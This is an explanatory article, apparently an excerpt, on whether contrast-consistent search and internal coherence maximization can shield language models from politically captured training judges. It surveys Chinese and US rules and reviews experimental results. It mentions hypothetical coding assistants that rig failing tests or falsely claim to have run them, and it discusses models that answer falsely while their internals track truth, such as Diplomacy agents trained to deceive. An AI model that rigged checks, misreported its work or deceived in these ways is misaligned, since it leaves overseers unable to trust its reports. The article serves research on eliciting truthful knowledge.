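# Can Consistency Training and Unsupervised Elicitation Protect AI Models from Ideological Capture?

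## What it means to capture a judge, and what a method without one promises

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People now consult chatbots, which run on these models, about history, medicine and politics. A chatbot's answers on disputed matters depend partly on the text it learned from and partly on which answers its developers rewarded afterwards. Rewarding answers requires a judge, which here means any person, institution or model whose verdicts serve as the standard of correctness in training or testing. Whoever controls the judge can steer the model toward a political line.

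Some methods don't use a judge's verdicts. Consistency training rewards a model for answers that agree with one another, and unsupervised elicitation draws out what a model has already learned, without giving it correct answers. The two best-known examples are contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a small classifier on a model's internal activity to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of answers that a model can best predict from one another. Both were designed for tasks that people cannot grade well. The idea that they might also protect a model from a grader with a political agenda is an inference from how they work.

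### Where the judge sits

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. The first produces a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text (a "token"), and its parameters are adjusted to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over an enormous corpus. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to rate anything, and a base model trained on party newspapers, court records and chemistry textbooks can continue text of each kind. But people still choose the corpus by deciding which sites to collect and which pages to discard, and any filter they use to pass or fail pages is already a judge.

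A base model makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question like "What caused the famine?" with four more exam questions instead of an answer. Post-training is the later stage that teaches it to answer, which developers can do in several ways. They can pay people to write good answers and train the model to imitate these demonstrations, in which case the writers and whoever drafted their instructions are the judge. For mathematics and code, they can check the model's output against an answer key, a complete assignment of answers to a set of questions, and then the judge is the author of the key. They can also have a second language model grade the output against written principles.

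Developers most often use human opinion through a reward model. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Because ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers use them to train this model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r, fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring A to B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then shifts the chatbot toward high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behavior.

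Suppose the raters' handbook has a rule to prefer answers that credit the governing party with a fall in unemployment, and the raters apply it to a few hundred comparisons. The reward model fits the pattern and may extend it to answers about wages and prices that no rater ever saw, so a captured judge can affect many scores with few verdicts. The formula doesn't record why a rater preferred A, so a preference for the party enters it as the same kind of number as a preference for accuracy.

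Ideological capture is control of a judge, a corpus or another input by a party that wants training to reward its political line rather than accuracy. A pool of raters who happen to lean one way will bias a model, but this isn't capture because they don't intend it. The definition applies to any political line, including one the reader shares.

### Two governments' rules

China regulates the content of public chatbots directly. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public on the mainland, but not research or other uses that never reach that public. Article 4 requires providers and users to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" and, as translated in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*,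 to "not generate content prohibited by laws". The ban covers incitement to overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The article also requires measures against discrimination by race, faith or sex.

Article 7 of the Measures requires providers to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data". Article 8 regulates the judge when people tag data by hand. The provider must write tagging rules that meet the requirements of the Measures, spot-check the tags and train the taggers in legal compliance.

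The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets procedures and numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers must reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that begins with violations of socialist core values and also covers discrimination, breaches of copyright and invasions of privacy. They must filter all training data before use. Annotators, who label examples, must be trained and assessed before they start work, and at least one auditor must approve each safety annotation. At least 90 percent of sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. For accuracy, developers must bring output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which partly ties correctness to what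 most people already believe or most approved sources already contain.

A model also cannot pass the standard's reference tests by refusing every question. Alongside questions that a model should refuse, the tests must include at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. Regulators may not be able to hold companies firmly to these requirements. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry.

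The 2023 measures remain current. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes them as part of a regulatory framework that China is still refining. It also relays the internet regulator's statement that review of training and output content had become stricter for Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and other chatbots. The campaign's stated targets were fabricated information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and did not include political dissent.

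In the United States, the pressure comes through government purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, governs only the language models that federal agencies buy, and states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. Agencies may buy only models whose developers followed two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is lacking. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user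 prompts them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement that such judgments be visible by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

The guidance came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending. OMB's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing rules. It lapses after two years unless the director decides otherwise. OMB restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies that want closer scrutiny may ask for a vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics, and for a list of changes made to satisfy any foreign government's regulations, including China's.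 Hickok (2026) objected that OMB had let vendors evaluate themselves.

Two agencies have since taken different approaches. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has a contract clause effective from 19 October 2026 that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and to suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon kept the principles. Its head of contracting policy called compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October 2026 and supplied template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance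 on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

Both governments ask for truth, and both give officials a say in what counts as a departure from it. The Chinese rules reach much further. An American developer can decline federal contracts and sell whatever model it likes to everyone else, but a developer offering a public chatbot in mainland China cannot opt out. The Chinese rules also cover training data and annotators, while the American ones mostly ask for documents.

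Whether either amounts to capture depends on aims that the texts do not settle. China's Measures openly set a political standard next to the factual one, though a defender can point out that other countries also police much of what the Measures prohibit. Trump's order sets accuracy as the standard and treats DEI as a capture that developers had already carried out. It says that one model's images changed the race and sex of historical figures because its training put DEI ahead of accuracy. A critic can reply that the order's only example of dogma is one side's ideas, which will push a vendor who wants the contract toward the other side. The two sides disagree about which judge has been captured, and appointing a new judge does not resolve this, because the new one is open to the same charge.

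### Symmetric and asymmetric methods

In his March 2017 essay on political argument among people, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", the blogger Scott Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons from asymmetric ones. A symmetric weapon works equally well for either side, while an asymmetric one is stronger in the hands of "the good guys". In the passage quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, he classed violence, narrative and rhetoric as symmetric and logical debate as asymmetric. He observed that rhetoric had worked for persuaders with entirely different ideologies. Someone who relies on symmetric weapons may still win, he wrote, but "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence" (quoted in GreaterWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*).

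He argued that debate favours the right side provided everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he allowed that this may never happen. Davis Kingsley, another writer in the same circle, added that a weapon can also be asymmetric in favour of the bad side.

A method for training language models is asymmetric if it works better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Ratings are symmetric, because a reward model fits the ministry's preferences as readily as the historian's. Consistency looks more promising. True statements cannot contradict one another, so an honest answer key passes the test without extra effort, whereas a liar has to keep the story straight across every question anyone might ask. The method's asymmetry depends on how hard that is for the liar. Kingsley's warning also applies here. An honest record of a disputed event contains conflicting testimony, and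 a propaganda office can issue a version with none, so a test that rewards agreement might, in a bad case, favour the propaganda.

### The promise and the three claims inside it

A little notation makes the promise exact. Let Q be a set of questions, M a base model and y an answer key for Q, with one label (true or false, say) for each question. In ordinary training, developers obtain verdicts V from a judge and favour whatever agrees with V. A judge-free objective J is a target computed from the model's own outputs or activations, and the method looks for

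y\* = the answer key y that maximises J(y; M, Q).

V does not appear in that line, so bribing the raters, rewriting their handbook or replacing the officials who wrote it would not change y\*. A method that uses no supplied answers gives no one the chance to supply partisan ones.

As far as it goes, that reasoning is sound. It runs together three claims, however, which need separate evidence.

1. **The method uses no labels.** Anyone can check this by reading the procedure and looking for a point at which correct answers enter.
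2. **No one can steer its result.** This asks for much more, because M, Q and J must all lie beyond the reach of an interested party. A ministry that filters the corpus changes M. A researcher who picks the questions changes Q.
3. **Its result is true.** Even an answer key that nobody can influence may be wrong, as a stopped clock is wrong for most of the day however incorruptible it is.

The truth claim is hard to test because checking whether y\* is correct means comparing it with a trusted answer key, and whoever wrote that key is a judge. This hardly matters for arithmetic, where everyone accepts the same key. But there is often no widely accepted key for the questions that a government or movement would want to capture, so a good score on arithmetic doesn't show whether y\* is correct on political questions.

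A second difference between the methods' original purpose and this one is that a party may actively work against them. A judge who cannot follow a hard proof and a judge who serves a party both give labels that don't reliably track the truth, and a method that uses no labels avoids both. But the overtaxed judge is not trying to defeat the method, while a party that has lost control of the ratings has a strong reason to manipulate the corpus or the choice of questions instead. Evidence that a method copes with weak supervision therefore does not yet show that it withstands an opponent.

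There are three possible positions on political capture, all extending arguments first made about supervision or about coherence in general. The first is that consistency methods escape capture because they use no judge that a party could corrupt. The second is that consistency cannot distinguish truth from coherent error, so a well-made body of falsehoods passes the same test as the facts. The third is that the outcome depends on what was captured. A base model trained on an open corpus may still contain answers that partisan post-training has suppressed, while one trained on a censored corpus may contain no better answers to elicit.

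## Contrast-consistent search: finding answers from consistency across negations

The view that consistency methods escape capture began as a claim about logic. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued that few features of a language model other than truth are likely to obey such rules. If so, searching inside the model for a feature that obeys them should find truth, even without labels for which statements are true.

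"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" addresses the limits of human supervision. A model that learns to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, and one that learns from ratings may learn errors that the raters can't detect. But truth is useful for many tasks, so the paper's method relies on the expectation that models represent it internally even when their output is false. Applying that argument to a politically captured judge is an inference.

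### Building the probe

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. One can treat a list of d activations as a point in d-dimensional space. CCS trains its small classifier, called a probe, on these points without changing the model.

Contrast-consistent search starts with a set of yes-no questions, each written twice to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one version is true, and whoever prepares the data need not know which. The model reads both versions, and the researcher records the activations at the last token of each, written φ⁺ for the "Yes" version and φ⁻ for the "No" version.

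These two points differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. CCS normalizes the activations to remove the first difference. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each φ⁺ and the average "No" activation from each φ⁻, which removes whatever the word itself contributes to every text that ends in it. The difference between true and false texts should remain, because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

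The probe then turns each normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ · φ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that converts reward-model scores into probabilities. Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version, read as the probability that this version is true, and p⁻ its output for the "No" version. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two penalties, or losses, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

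consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text also gets zero loss, though it can't tell true from false. The confidence loss rules this out by requiring at least one of the two probabilities to be near zero. On its own, the confidence loss would allow a probe that outputs 0 for every text, treating both "Yes" and "No" as false, but the consistency loss for that probe is 1, its maximum. The two losses together push the probe toward confident, opposite answers.

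To answer a question after training, CCS averages the two routes to a "Yes":

p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

If p̃ is above 0.5 the answer is "Yes", at least provisionally.

### Which side is true

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" version of the cat question a probability of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The averaged prediction is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the predicted answer is that cats are mammals. If the two probabilities are swapped, the consistency loss is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is still 0.04, so the total is the same. But the averaged prediction is now 0.15, which changes the predicted answer to cats not being mammals.

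The loss therefore rewards a probe for sorting statements into two opposed groups, and gives no information about which group is the true one. (The original confidence loss does have a slight tilt, because it favours pairs whose probabilities add up to less than 1 over pairs that overshoot by the same amount. This has nothing to do with truth, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected it with a symmetric version.)

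Burns and colleagues used labels to decide which of the probe's two groups was the true one. They scored each test set under both readings and reported the higher accuracy. They did this to simplify the evaluation, and they also described a method that needs no labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. One of the two statements must then be true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false. The group that the probe puts this compound statement in is therefore the false group. The method requires a model that represents the truth of "and" statements correctly, and they presented it only as something that works in principle.

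Later researchers have mostly kept using labels to choose between the two directions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which introduced ICM and reports higher scores for it than for CCS, took the better direction when it tested CCS. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The CCS implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model output, uses its training labels only to make this choice.

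The choice between the two readings matters a good deal for capture, because whoever makes it can turn every answer into its opposite. But that person can't falsify the history of one famine and leave the other answers alone. Reversing the answers would also reverse the one about cats, which anyone would notice. A judge who can make only this choice has much less room to distort the answers than one who rates them one at a time.

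### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021 and on ten datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a film review was favourable, what topic a text was about, whether one sentence followed from another, and which ending suited a story. They compared CCS with zero-shot answering, in which the model gives whichever answer it finds more probable. Because models often lean toward one answer regardless of the question, they also calibrated the zero-shot answers by moving the threshold until the two answers were equally common. As an upper bound, they trained an ordinary probe with the correct labels. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

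| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

An average gain of four points is modest, and more than half of it comes from T5 alone. It is more striking that a method with no labels in its training objective, and no access to the model's stated answers, could match the accuracy of those answers at all. CCS accuracy also varied about half as much as zero-shot accuracy when the researchers rephrased the prompt. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent on the other datasets, which suggests that it hadn't just learned something specific to reviews. Still, CCS fell well short of the supervised probe, so the activations contained a good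 deal of usable information that CCS missed.

Labels also entered less visibly, when the researchers balanced each dataset so that both answers were correct equally often, which requires knowing the correct answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* makes this objection and concludes that the method may not be truly unsupervised. Balance could matter because of the normalization step. If "Yes" were the right answer to every question, subtracting the average "Yes" activation would also remove the signal for truth.

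Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1, a more recent model, on proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. CCS did significantly worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced. To their surprise, it did about as well as with the balanced set, or better, when every solution was incorrect. Imbalance therefore doesn't always do damage, but nobody can yet predict when it will. This is a problem for disputed political claims, because there is no agreed answer key for balancing the training set.

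### A model led to answer wrongly

The experiment closest to political capture studied models that gave wrong answers. Burns and colleagues preceded each real question with a series of absurd questions and answers, which claimed, for example, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that telescopes work by emitting beams from the eye. Language models tend to continue the pattern of the preceding text, so the researchers hoped the models would answer the real questions falsely too.

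With UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, calibrated zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model's output became less reliable, but its activations still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

If this held generally, it would be good news for anyone worried about partisan post-training, because a probe could read answers that the training had suppressed but not erased. Burns and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which agents are trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying. Such agents might learn to deceive other players while still representing internally that they were lying.

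The paper itself makes fairly clear that the evidence for this is thin. The false prefix had little effect on most of the other models, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose. A prefix of correct answers had much the same effect on model behaviour as a prefix of wrong ones, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have dropped because the format was unfamiliar, not because the answers in the prefix were wrong. The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA the activations came from. The model has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS held up on the encoder, but on the decoder its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, nearly as large a drop as in the zero-shot answers. The researchers did not test models that actively lie, because they knew of no way to set up such a test.

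More recent work is less reassuring. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3, a family of chat models from Google. The researchers used labelled questions to find a direction in the activations that separated factual answers from false ones. They then replayed scripted conversations to the model, including one in which the model's lines praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended with it describing itself as a god. Answers to basic science questions mostly stayed on the correct side of the dividing line, but for questions about the conversation's topic, the factual and false answers switched sides.

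In tests, CCS usually beat chance when no conversation preceded the question, but usually did worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation. A probe that does worse than chance is more dangerous than one that performs at chance, because it tends to pick the wrong answer.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversal to role-play rather than a lasting change in the model's knowledge. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the activations swung back and forth as the model switched sides. The effect was stronger in the larger Gemma models than in the smallest, so the reassuring 2022 result may not carry over to the chatbots people use now.

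Neither experiment involved partisan post-training, which changes a model's parameters, while a prefix or a conversation changes only its input. But post-training does teach a model a role. If that role is a loyal spokesman, the activations would probably shift on the spokesman's subjects and stay the same on arithmetic and astronomy. A probe could then pass every check on uncontroversial questions but fail on the contested ones it was needed for.

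### How much the consistency rule contributes

The argument for CCS credits its success to the logical rules in its loss. A simple test is to use a method without those rules. Burns and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique for finding the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. They applied it to the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻, one for each question, and split the questions into two groups by which side of zero they fell on along that direction. PCA has no explicit rule about negation, yet it averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, against 71.2 for CCS, and its average barely changed under the misleading prefix.

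This happens because the two versions of a question are almost identical, so subtracting one from the other cancels nearly everything they share. Normalization has already removed the effect of the words "Yes" and "No". If truth is the main thing left, it will point one way for questions whose answer is "Yes" and the opposite way for the others, producing the widest spread. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that CCS also classifies using only these differences. The averaged prediction exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ > p⁻. Because σ is an increasing function, this happens exactly when θ · (φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0, and the constant b cancels.

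In their comparison over five datasets, PCA averaged 73 percent and CCS 71. Randomly chosen directions scored 64, so the two methods improved on them by only 9 and 7 points. They also recommend against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On one dataset the outputs were confident but only about 52 percent accurate, while activations from another part of the same model gave outputs close to 0.5 that were about 98 percent accurate.

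CCS and PCA also tend to give the same answers. Two unrelated classifiers that are each right 80 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of questions: 64 percent where both are right and 4 percent where both are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues calculated this expected agreement for CCS and PCA on three models and three datasets, and found that the actual agreement was higher in every case. They took this as support for the view that the consistency condition has little effect. The result is good evidence that both methods find much the same feature, but it doesn't show what that feature is, since two methods that had both found truth would also agree.

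It would be going too far to say that PCA ignores consistency altogether. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the positions of φ⁺ and φ⁻ along some direction. After normalization each averages zero, so the spread that PCA maximises is

mean of (s⁺ − s⁻)² = mean of (s⁺)² + mean of (s⁻)² − 2 × mean of (s⁺ s⁻).

The squared terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore shares some of the logic of contrast-consistent search, and that shared part comes from the contrast pairs.

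The most careful study of the mechanism, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025), found a case in which the explicit consistency rule does help. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama 2 with both losses and with each alone. On film reviews, the full method scored 87 percent, the confidence loss alone 81, and the consistency loss alone 60. They found that the confidence loss draws the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot, which PCA also finds. CCS and PCA scored almost the same on activations from the answer word. On activations from the full stop after it, PCA fell to between 51 and 56 percent on three datasets, while CCS stayed above 90. Presumably the activations there varied more along some other direction, and the consistency rule kept the probe from settling on it.

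It does not always do so. On a dataset about everyday causes and effects, Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction tracked whether an outcome was pleasant or unpleasant, and CCS typically did little better than guessing. On another dataset, its accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent depending only on the random numbers used to start training.

CCS finds truth when truth is the most prominent difference between the two halves of a contrast pair, as it is for the question of whether cats are mammals. When the question concerns a famine on which a government has an official position, the halves also differ in which one the government endorses. Endorsement reverses under negation just as truth does, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that such a feature can achieve as low a loss as truth.

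## Internal coherence maximization: training a model on its own most coherent labels

Features other than truth can satisfy the consistency rule behind CCS, so *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also requires that the model be able to predict each answer from all the others. ICM combines the two requirements. The method dates from June 2025, and the paper was revised in January 2026. Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, is a co-author.

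On several standard tests, ICM's labels trained models about as well as correct labels did. No consistency method has yet produced a stronger result. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues for the AI company Anthropic, does not discuss political capture, so applying the results to it is an inference.

### The score

ICM uses a base model's ordinary ability to continue a text, without reading its activations. For example, a prompt might list a hundred claims about arithmetic, each followed by "True" or "False", and end with a claim that has no label. The base model gives each of the two words a probability based on both the pattern in the list and what it learned in training. The correct label will usually get a high probability if the labels in the list are correct, but random labels give the model no pattern to continue.

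Let D be a set of questions xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Mutual predictability repeats this test for every label in the set:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other questions and labels in D).

The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certainty and falls as the probability falls, so P(D) is never above zero, and it is highest when the labels follow a single concept that the model knows. Unfortunately it is also high when every label is "True", since that pattern is very easy to continue. The second term, I(D), counts contradictions. The rules behind it are simple: two different answers to one problem cannot both be true, and response A cannot be better than response B while B is better than A. The full score is

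U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

α sets how heavily predictability is weighted relative to contradictions. The researchers started it at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. They did this without checking against any correct answers. U is a judge-free objective because it doesn't include any rater's verdict.

To illustrate the score, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses four statements about honesty and unit tests, which are small automatic checks that programmers write for their code. The labels False, True, False, True score well. A similar set, with invented probabilities, shows why. Suppose one coding assistant can either rig a failing test or admit the failure, and another can either claim falsely to have run its tests or admit that it skipped them. The statements to label are:

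1. Rigging the test is more honest than admitting the failure.
2. Admitting the failure is more honest than rigging the test.
3. The false claim is more honest than the admission.
4. The admission is more honest than the false claim.

| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | I(D) | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
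| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.97 | 4 | −10.1 |

(The formula for I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.) The third row contains no contradiction, but it treats candor as honest in one case and dishonest in the other, so three of its labels do little to help predict the fourth. The second row is the reverse of the first, and CCS cannot choose between two such rows. In ICM, the base model has already learned meanings for "honest" and "True", which tips the score toward the first row. The choice then depends on how the training corpus used those words.

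The last row scores highest, although it is absurd. At this value of α, the penalty for contradictions is too small to outweigh the benefit of a very predictable pattern. The researchers had the same problem in practice. Maximizing U alone left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly.

### The search

A thousand true-or-false questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys, far too many to try. ICM builds up one key a label at a time.

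1. It picks a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random. With no examples at all the model hardly grasps the task, and random labels for the whole dataset often trap the search in a bad key.
2. It picks another example, favouring those that a consistency rule ties to examples it has already labelled. It may also return to an old example and change its label.
3. It gives the example whichever label the base model finds more probable in light of the current labels.
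4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and takes the one with the highest U. Because this happens before the final decision, one correct newcomer can overturn a wrong label that was there first.
5. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen, it keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and drops as the search goes on.

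The last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard search technique. A change that lowers U by 10 has a 37 percent chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 0.04 percent chance by the thousandth. Accepting some worse changes early lets the search leave a mediocre set of labels that no single change would improve, and rejecting nearly all of them later keeps it from wandering. The random start has a limited effect, since even starting with only wrong labels lowered the method's accuracy only moderately.

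The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels, or put as many labelled examples as will fit into its prompt. Too few long chatbot conversations fit into a prompt, so for these they wrote a variant that divides the data into parts, trains the model on all parts but one, and has it relabel the part left out. Where labels in a linked group conflict, the variant keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to be consistent with it.

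### The results on standard tests

The main experiments used Meta's open Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for everything else. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the model had to mark proposed solutions right or wrong. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot responses, and the model had to choose the more helpful and harmless one. In the author-gender task, it had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written.

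| Accuracy (%) with | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | not tested |

The dataset's labels are the correct answers, except in Alpaca, where they are the opinions of individual human raters. The labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, are its majority answers from ten attempts at each question. ICM scored within about a point of correct labels wherever they existed, and it beat CCS by 10 to 28 points. That comparison favoured CCS, because the researchers used correct labels to pick both its best layer and its direction.

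The TruthfulQA figure should be discounted because the consistency rule for this dataset reportedly came from the correct labels themselves. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a January 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports that the rule required two answers to the same question to share a label if their correct labels matched, and to differ if they did not. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule links these answers, so a model that is sure about Rome can get the label for Saint Petersburg from the rule, even if it has no idea about Saint Petersburg.

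ICM's developers had worried about a similar leak. They thought their results were "too good to be true", so they moved the labels to a separate file and reran the search, and one of them replicated the findings with different code and a different model. But removing the labels would not stop this leak if the groupings stayed in the file. So the claim that ICM uses no labels is false for at least their TruthfulQA experiment, and nobody has measured how many of the 90.9 points depend on the leak.

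On Alpaca, a model trained with ICM scored higher than one trained on human ratings, but the test labels also came from humans. Each human training label was one rater's opinion, and each test label was the majority vote of four raters. The ICM model probably did better because it avoided the individual mistakes and quirks that a majority vote averages out. If the raters had shared a political bias, the test labels would have reflected it, and a model without the bias would have lost points.

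The correct answers are more certain in the author-gender task, because the bloggers reported their own gender. Five native English speakers hired as annotators correctly labeled 60 percent of a sample of the test pairs, but only 53.8 percent of the training examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* notes that these training labels were perfectly consistent, but this did not make them accurate. ICM scored 79.7 percent, far above what these annotators could have taught the model. But the base model already beat them without any labels, scoring roughly 65 percent in the original experiments and roughly 75 percent when Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the test.

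### An assistant without human ratings

The most ambitious experiment used ICM to replace the human raters in a commercial training process. The researchers took 5,000 pairs of responses and used ICM, with the base model of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, to label which response in each pair was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

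The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels learned faster and did better on chat and safety, but worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants, so any preference it shared with one of them would have raised that assistant's score.

The results were more favourable in the 2025 version of the experiment. Wen and colleagues report that an assistant built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60 percent of direct comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart. With the stronger model, the two assistants were about even. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, 5,000 human labels did better on average than ICM for Claude 4 Sonnet, largely because of two difficult sections on which most other reward models scored close to chance. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs did beat training on 512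 human-labelled pairs. The researchers still expect unsupervised methods to overtake human labels once models are better than people at most of the tasks in question. They may be right, but the comparison between these two models suggests the opposite. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have since applied ICM to moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

### Which parts of the method matter

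To test whether ICM works simply because models tolerate some bad labels, the researchers trained models on labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. These models always did substantially worse. The researchers guess that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the result of training depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Nobody has run this test with errors that all favour one party, which is the version that bears on capture.

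Removing the consistency rules moderately reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always caused the search to collapse into giving every example the same label. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* concludes that the rules mainly prevent this collapse and that mutual predictability is responsible for most of the method's success.

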